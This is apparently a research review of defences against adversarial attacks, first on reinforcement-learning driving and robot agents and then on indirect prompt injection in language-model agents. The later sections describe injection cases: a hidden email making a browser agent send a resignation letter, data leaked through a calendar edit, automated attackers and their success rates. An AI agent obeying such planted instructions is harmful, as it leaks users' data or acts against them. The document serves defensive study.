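The controller in the Waterloo thesis supervises the throttle and the brake together. It adjusts an unsafe command gently instead of replacing it. During training, the agent is penalised for each command that needs correcting, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to corrections. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports better safety in risky manoeuvres, under ordinary disturbances and under attack.

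Such a controller avoids the detector's problem with rare attacks because an intervention without an attack need not be a false alarm. The correction is still useful when ordinary traffic creates a dangerous gap. The controller also focuses protection on dangerous moments without slowing the car elsewhere. For the left turn, it seems a better complement to focused training than an attack detector that stops the car, possibly in the oncoming lane.

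But a controller that calculates h from the falsified distance and speed may approve the action the attacker wants. It needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot reach, such as a separate radar. It also has to block the turn before it starts, because once the car is across the oncoming lane with another vehicle close, neither braking nor accelerating may be safe. That requires forecasting the traffic, and a pessimistic forecast would bring back the caution that focused defence is meant to avoid.

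### Is there a fixed amount of protection?

Training against the strongest attacker can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns when no attack occurs. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarial training on four simulated robots. The table gives the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the share of episodes that would have to contain that attack before adversarial training earned more on average.

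| Robot | Ordinary: no attack / worst attack | Adversarial: no attack / worst attack | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 52% |
| Two-legged walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 74% |
| Four-legged robot | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 44% |

Without an attack, the adversarially trained robots received between 32% and 72% less reward, so their average reward is worse unless attacks are very common. But average reward is a poor measure of safety, since a defender may be willing to give up half of a robot's speed to prevent one fatal accident.

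The figures show that protection can reduce ordinary reward, but not that it has to. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that the policy with the highest ordinary reward can also be the most robust, assuming that no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. Under that assumption, an agent could in principle take the best action on both true and false observations and lose no ordinary reward.

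Li, Lv and colleagues therefore look for the cause in training. Gradient training stops improving a policy when no small change to its weights raises the reward. In their analysis, the strongest attacker creates many such stopping points, where the policy is robust but performs badly. In one small example, adversarial training can stop at a robust policy whose gain over the worst possible policy is less than half of what ordinary training achieves.

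The paper's own method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the policy is less likely to get stuck. It consistently did better than training against the strongest attacker, whether or not the agent was under attack. Improving both would be impossible if agents had a fixed capacity to split between protection and performance, so "defensive capacity" is a misleading description of what limits them, at least at the level that current training methods reach.

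Even if the network could learn to handle every moment well, training time may be scarce. Every attacked sample in a batch of 64 takes the place of a clean one, so the defender has to divide the attacked samples among moments. But practice at one moment can help at others. A driver that learns to recover from a false observation on the approach to a junction may be able to use the same skill inside it.

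The assumption behind the proof is also least plausible at critical moments. Suppose a car needs a gap of at least 60 metres to turn safely. If distances up to 200 metres are scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets the attacker change the observed distance by up to 10 metres. When the car observes 60 metres, the actual gap may be 50, where it should wait, or 70, where it should go, so it can't be both as fast as possible and safe against the attack. On an empty road, no change of this size affects the best action, so the car could be protected there without slowing it down.

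This reverses part of the usual argument for focused defence. If an agent can be protected at ordinary moments without losing performance, then performance is no reason to leave those moments unguarded. The trade-off between speed and safety is hardest to avoid at the moments that focused defence is supposed to protect. The remaining reasons to focus are that practice is limited and that current training methods often give up a lot of performance for protection they could have achieved with a smaller loss.

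### A guarding game

The last premise concerns an attacker who responds to the defence. A simple game shows when focus wins. Suppose one moment gives the attacker a 0.9 chance of causing a crash and ten other moments give 0.3 each. The defender has one unit of protection to divide among them. A share x at a moment with chance p reduces that chance to

p · (1 − x)

The attacker knows the division and strikes once, at the best remaining moment.

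Focused defence is clearly better here. If the defender spreads protection evenly, each moment gets 1/11 of it, and an attack at the worst moment still succeeds with probability 0.9 · 10/11 = 0.82. If the defender puts all the protection on the worst moment, attacks there always fail, so the attacker moves to another moment and succeeds with probability 0.30.

The best division does slightly better still. It leaves the attacker with the same chance v at every moment, since otherwise the defender could move some protection to the moment with the highest chance. Bringing a moment from p down to v takes a share of 1 − v/p, and the shares must add up to 1:

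(1 − v/0.9) + 10 · (1 − v/0.3) = 1

The solution is v = 0.29. The worst moment gets about 0.68 of the protection and each of the others about 0.03. The remaining third of the protection barely helps because it is spread over ten moments, so the weaker moments set a minimum for v that focusing the defence further cannot lower.

Other numbers change the result:

| Chances before protection | Spread evenly | All on the worst moment | Best division | Share on the worst moment in the best division |
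|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| One at 0.9, one at 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Complete focus loses to even spreading in the last two cases. With n moments, focus wins only if the second-worst chance is less than (1 − 1/n) times the worst. When there are many moments, even spreading gives each one so little protection that focus wins unless the two worst are almost equally dangerous. Spreading is a much better option when there are only two moments, because focus then wins only if the lower chance is less than half the higher one.

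The best division also depends on how much protection is available. With three units in the first case, it puts only 0.74 on the worst moment and shares 2.26 among the other ten, which lowers the attacker's chance of success to 0.23. Focused defence therefore suits scarce protection, and a defender with more should put most of the extra into the less dangerous moments.

Mistakes about which moment is worst do less damage to the argument than one might expect. Return to the first case and suppose the defender picks the right moment with probability q and otherwise protects a weaker one completely. The attacker's average chance is

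0.3 · q + 0.9 · (1 − q)

This is below the 0.82 of an even spread once q exceeds 14%, while a blind guess would be right 9% of the time. So even a rough measure of criticality can justify some focus. But focusing carries a large risk even when it does better on average, because a defender who picks wrongly leaves the attacker with the full 0.9.

A larger attack budget makes a crash more likely even when the defence is completely focused. If the attacker can strike at three different moments and the chances are independent, complete focus leaves a crash probability of 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, compared with 0.30 for a single strike. If the attacker strikes at all ten weaker moments, the probability rises to 0.97. An even spread does worse in both cases, at 0.90 and 0.99, so focus is still the better defence here, but neither is adequate against these larger budgets.

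The game also assumes that every extra share of protection helps as much as the last. If the driver learns the most from the first hours of practice at a moment, the defender should spread protection more widely. For example, if the chance is p · e^(−3x) instead of p · (1 − x), the best division of one unit in the first case puts only 0.42 on the worst moment. Nobody has measured these chances or curves for a real driving policy, so we can use the game to see what focus depends on, but not to decide how much focus CARRL should use.

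### Retraining can move the weak point

In the guarding game, protecting one moment never makes another more dangerous, but retraining a neural network might, because the same weights control the agent's behaviour everywhere. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues warn that retraining a victim against one strong attack can worsen its performance against others, citing evidence from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019).

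Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing each other. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, but a specially trained one won 86% without ever standing up, by falling into contorted positions that confused the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the same blocker won almost no games, so it had been winning because of what the runner observed and hardly ever by physically getting in the way.

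Fine-tuning the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's wins to about 10%. The runner also lost its ability to beat the normal blocker, though training against both opponents reduced this problem. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but by a different method, physically getting in the runner's way.

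This partly supports the warning. The clearest loss was against a normal opponent, and the results with new adversaries show that retraining failed to remove the weakness in general, but not that it made every other attack stronger. The experiment also did not test timing, since the adversary controlled its own body throughout the game. But it illustrates how a defence that looks excellent against the attacker it was trained on can leave another weakness just as large.

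Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues propose giving the attacker time to find such openings during training. For every small update to the victim, the attacker first learns its best response to the current policy. In a version that needs less computation, both learn at once, but the attacker takes much larger steps. They prove that the victim's average worst-case performance then approaches the best achievable. The proof covers policies that store separate action probabilities for every state, so it does not extend to a driving network.

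They tested the idea on a simple poker game and on simulated wrestling. In poker, the version with an exact best response learned fastest and left the victim least exploitable. In wrestling, victims trained against a faster-learning attacker resisted new attackers better than those trained with equal learning speeds or by playing against themselves. This suggests that focused defence should retrain the attacker thoroughly after each small change to the driver, so the attacker can find when a moment that was once a poor target has become the best one to attack. CARRL alternates training for the same purpose, but without such a guarantee.

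### Keeping several policies

A defender can spread protection across several policies. PROTECTED, the method in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), trains policies with different strengths and chooses among them during use. It keeps only non-dominated policies, meaning those that no mixture of the others can match against every attacker. For example, it could keep both a fast driving policy and a cautious one, because the fast one does better without an attack and the cautious one does better under a strong attack.

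Training adds one policy at a time. The algorithm looks for a new policy and an attacker against which that policy does much better than any policy already in the set. It stops when the possible gain is small. The attacker is not always the strongest one, because the algorithm is looking for a situation that the existing policies handle badly.

In use, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. It then updates the probabilities:

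new probability ∝ e^(η · total credited reward)

Here η sets how quickly the choice changes. The policy just used receives a credit equal to its reward divided by the probability of choosing it, and the others receive nothing. For example, a policy chosen with probability 0.25 that earns 10 points gets a credit of 40. Dividing by the probability makes up for the three episodes out of four, on average, when that policy isn't chosen and can't earn anything.

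Liu, Deng and colleagues tested a set of five policies on the same four kinds of robot. The table compares the set with WocaR-RL, which estimates worst-case values without training an attacker. The strong attack in the table is the one they described as the strongest at the time, although another attack did more damage to the hopping robot.

| Robot | WocaR-RL: no attack / strong attack | Five policies: no attack / strong attack |
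|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Four-legged robot | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The five policies earned more reward in every comparison in the table, although several of the differences are within the spread between episodes. They did slightly worse than WocaR-RL under another attack on HalfCheetah. These results are further evidence against a fixed trade-off between protection and ordinary performance. Training took about twice as long.

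The method also did well on the four-legged robot when the attack switched on and off between periods. In theory, the set of policies may have to be very large. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct a task with only two states and two actions in which, for episodes of H steps, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls clearly short of the best possible. For 30 steps, 2ᴴ is more than a billion. In their experiments, however, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods.

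Finding the right policy took up to 800 episodes. The averages in the table come from only 50, so they presumably describe the agent after it has settled on one. For a car, 800 left turns is a long time to learn that it is under attack. The proven limit on the average loss is weaker still. With K policies, T episodes and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it is

2H · √( K · ln K / T )

plus whatever the best policy in the set falls short by. For thirty steps, five policies and 800 episodes, the formula allows a loss of 6 points per episode out of a possible 30. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 29,000 episodes.

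Rare attacks cause a more basic problem. If one episode in a thousand contains an attack, the car has a 45% chance of meeting none in its first 800 episodes and will probably meet no more than one. The method will then favour whichever policy does best without an attack, which may be the least protected one. The method judges policies by average reward, and by that measure the choice is correct, because one crash in a thousand episodes hardly changes the average. The car would need to switch to a safer policy during the episode, before it enters the junction, just as the planner in the fast-or-slow example slows down for a single dangerous step.

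## Language-model agents: one hostile instruction in a long task

Rare attacks also threaten language-model agents, which carry out tasks for a user by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the model act outside the conversation, for example by opening a web page, reading an inbox or making a payment. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. An attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the letter.

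An inbox of fifty messages may contain only one hostile message, and the agent can do the damage by sending one email. In this respect, the attack resembles a sparse attack on a car.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the attacker's problem for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

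max over x, of E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ]

Here x is the planted text, u is the user's request, d is private data that the agent can access, and M is the model. A is 1 if the model's output calls a function that passes d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The expectation is over the many possible values of u and d, because the attacker has to write x without knowing either.

The formula has no switch bₜ because the attacker can't wait for a critical moment. Unlike an attacker targeting a car, this attacker writes the text once, and the user's task determines when the agent reads it, if it ever does.

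An attacker often does not need to wait for a critical moment, because the planted text can name the harmful action. A false observation makes a driving agent crash only if another vehicle is near, but an agent with access to email can send a message at almost any step. The planted text also stays in the model's input for later steps, while a false observation directly affects only one step. How critical a step is depends more on which tools and private data the agent has than on when the step occurs.

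This should make critical steps easier to recognise, since the developer knows which tools can send, pay or delete. But a list of dangerous tools can miss some routes of attack. In one of Shi and colleagues' two scenarios, the data leaks through an edit to the description of a shared calendar event, which looks far less dangerous than sending an email.

Planted text also has no equivalent of ε, because it can have any wording and almost any length. The smoothness penalties and noise-based guarantees for driving agents therefore don't carry over directly. A model that barely reacted to changes in its input would be useless, because one word in a genuine email can change what the agent should do. Developers instead limit which material the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page.

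### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Shi and colleagues prepared training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps. They first wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data. They then used automated attackers to search for planted texts that made the model leak the data. Finally, for each successful attack, they generated a safe response that ignored the planted text and completed the user's request. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning, which does not need a prepared response.

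Three attackers tested the finished model by searching for new texts to use against it. TAP and the actor-critic attacker write ordinary sentences, while beam search adds strings of random-looking text. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attacker's best text extracted a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
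|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the average improvement as about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, since the average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. A real attacker would use the strongest method, though, and TAP still succeeded in more than nine out of ten calendar conversations. The protection Gemini learned from other tools therefore transferred to the calendar against the two weaker attacks but hardly at all against TAP. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model in general, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes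 easier to attack.

They had first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The training data did not include the five tools in these prompts, so without new attackers the researchers would have concluded that the protection transferred well.

Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of ordinary usefulness. Their main evidence is that the trained model matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This shows that the model was still good at conversation, but not whether it had become worse at following legitimate instructions in an email or document. A version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have been a better comparison.

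### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Atlas's browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and private reasoning, and then revise it. OpenAI reports that some of the resulting attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The company then trained new versions of the agent against the attacks, prioritizing those that still succeeded. It released an updated agent but did not report how often attacks succeeded before or after the update.

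OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of this approach. The attacker, GPT-Red, trains alongside a varied group of defending models. It earns reward for a successful attack, while the defenders earn reward for resisting it and completing their original task. A defender that refused everything would resist every attack but lose the task reward, which should discourage uniform caution. The paper reports computation on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

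In a set of scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. Anthropic had written in November 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's result shows that this is no longer always true, although SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in attacks that use images.

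OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect injections in its own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to about an eighteenth. The security firm Gray Swan also tested the models on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of that model, and 8.5% for Astra.

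The second improvement is smaller, roughly threefold. The difference between the two measures may explain this, but a model could also improve more against the kind of attacker it trained with than against others. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers had not adapted them to Astra. As the Gemini results show, a new search against the finished model could succeed far more often than these attacks did.

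OpenAI says GPT-Red training did not affect normal capabilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests, but its account gives no figures for either claim.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome carries out tasks in a user's browser. Willison (2025) reports that attacks in its first pilot succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. He called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate".

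Anthropic then trained the model by reinforcement learning on simulated web pages containing injections, rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. It also improved the classifiers that scan everything the agent reads. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards. Both figures are the percentage of individual attacks encountered by the model that succeeded, not the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds.

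The same model did much worse in a later test that used attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 17.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The safeguards had cut the attack success rate by more than four fifths in the old test, but cut it by only about a twentieth in the new one. Anthropic also changed the grading and let the model reason at greater length, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

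In the new test, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards. With current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a rate of zero across 129 scenarios in the Opus 5 system card. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable at 95% confidence, even to the same attackers. Anthropic retired its earlier test because it had scored zero on that one too, and it describes prompt injection as "a moving target".

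### Repeated attempts and many users

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if the attacker can try again. The next table compares measured results for four Claude models with the chance of at least one success if attempts were independent, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the other two from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 4.6 agent operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards. The other results come from Gray Swan's tests.

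| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, especially after many attempts, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, and further attempts achieve little in the rest. The agent is therefore much more vulnerable on some tasks than it is on average. Safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts only to 57.1%, but in a restricted coding environment the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

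Results for different companies' models are harder to compare. Schneier quotes a 15-attempt rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI gives 27.0% on what appears to be the same benchmark, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra may not be on the same scale. Gray Swan's tracker avoids this problem. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, and they compromised the worst model, an open Nvidia model, 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's.

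An attacker can also practise on a simulated copy of an agent before attacking the real one. GPT-Red did this with an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

Planted text can also reach many users at once. If a text succeeds 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, about 20 will follow it. In the driving case, the attacker's budget covers one episode, but here the number of users matters at least as much as the number of attempts against each. This is why Shi and colleagues concentrate on texts that work in many conversations. They spent less than $10 creating one that was highly successful against an undefended Gemini 2.0.

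### Does the rate of attacks in training matter?

Neither Shi and colleagues nor the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic report an experiment that varies how often attacks occur in training, and no published study of language-model agents appears to have done so. The driving results on attack frequency therefore apply to these agents only by analogy. Every example in Gemini's added fine-tuning set contains an attack, but Shi and colleagues do not say how much of the model's training that set made up. OpenAI prioritizes attacks that still succeed, which is a kind of oversampling, but it does not select attacks by how rare or well timed they are.

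The analogy may not hold, because a language model, unlike a driving agent, has already learned from text about fraud and manipulation before it trains against attacks. A few examples might therefore teach it more, and dilution might matter less. But too many attacks could still do harm. If every training document contained a hostile instruction, the agent might come to distrust all instructions in documents, even when the user asks it to follow the steps in a colleague's email.

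An experiment could settle this by keeping the attacks, the number of attacked examples and the model fixed while varying the amount of clean data. It would need to test the agent on both attacks and legitimate tasks of the kind just described, because otherwise an agent that ignored every document would appear safest.

### Screening everything

The simplest uniform defence is to screen every text the agent reads. Shi and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and set it to flag 1% of harmless texts. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because an attack written in ordinary sentences has low perplexity. False alarms would also accumulate, as with the driving detectors. An agent that reads 50 harmless texts would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent.

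The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Anthropic's screening warns the model to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user, but lets the task continue. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than one that ends a car's journey, but Anthropic does not report how often false alarms occur or how many legitimate tasks they disrupt.

Refusing more requests is another uniform defence whose drawbacks are poorly documented. The clearest example comes from tests of deliberate misuse rather than injections. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also wrongly refuses more legitimate ones.

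### Guarding the consequential action

A focused defence instead restricts or checks the few actions that could do serious harm. In the Gemini tests, one of the simplest and most effective was a warning that Shi and colleagues added after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. On the calendar task, this reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, even though the attacker had adapted to the warning. Against Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time with adversarial training alone and 6.2% with the warning added.

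The warning protects against one kind of harm but also blocks legitimate uses, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent at the user's request. Shi and colleagues add that the warning probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra function call, than it would against longer attacks.

Asking for confirmation is more flexible, because the user can still approve a legitimate payment or message. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a policy on when to stop and ask. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The table gives OpenAI's figures for how often the models caused unintended outcomes.

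| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: without / with policy | GPT-6 Astra: without / with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% / 8.0% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% / 7.4% | 6.8% / 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% / 8.8% | 4.3% / 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% / 8.4% | 1.7% / 1.4% |

The policy helped most with transactions, which are easy to recognise as consequential. It helped less with data disclosure, perhaps because data can leak through actions that look harmless, as in the calendar scenario. It also made less difference for Astra, which caused far fewer unintended outcomes to begin with. The table does not include unnecessary questions, so how much the policy inconvenienced users is unknown.

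These tests used ambiguous tasks rather than injections, so they don't show whether the model would still ask the user when under attack. The model itself decides when to ask, and a planted instruction that gets it to send a message might also lead it to conclude that the user has already agreed. A separate check on the action would be harder to bypass.

Confirmation also depends on the user reading the question. Suppose an injection leads the agent to attempt a harmful action with probability h, a share q of those attempts triggers a question, and users refuse a share r of them. The chance of harm is

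h · (1 − q · r)

With invented values of 2% for h and 0.9 for q, the chance is 0.38% if users refuse nine times out of ten. If they are used to clicking "approve" and refuse only one time in five, it is 1.64%, so confirmation achieves little. Frequent questions probably make users less attentive, which is a reason to ask only about consequential actions. OpenAI tells Atlas users to review each request carefully, and Fortune (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" meant to keep them aware of the agent's actions on sensitive sites. None of the developers reports how often users approve harmful actions without reading the request.

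Anthropic has since moved away from relying on users. In the 2025 pilot, Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. A classifier can now compare every action with the user's original request and block those that don't match. Anthropic says this automatic approval is the default in the side panel of Cowork, its desktop agent. The classifier should interfere only with actions that look unsafe. An attacker on a web page cannot alter the user's request, so the request gives the classifier an independent source of information, much as a separate radar would for a car. However, the classifier can also see the latest screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text.

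Opus 5's rate fell from 3.8% to zero with both this classifier and input screening switched on. Anthropic does not report their separate effects, so we can't tell from this result whether the focused measure or the uniform one did more.

A developer or user can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts and so can't send email from them. The agent may still follow a planted instruction, but doing so can cause less damage. Tech Digest reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and told organisations to focus on reducing its impact.
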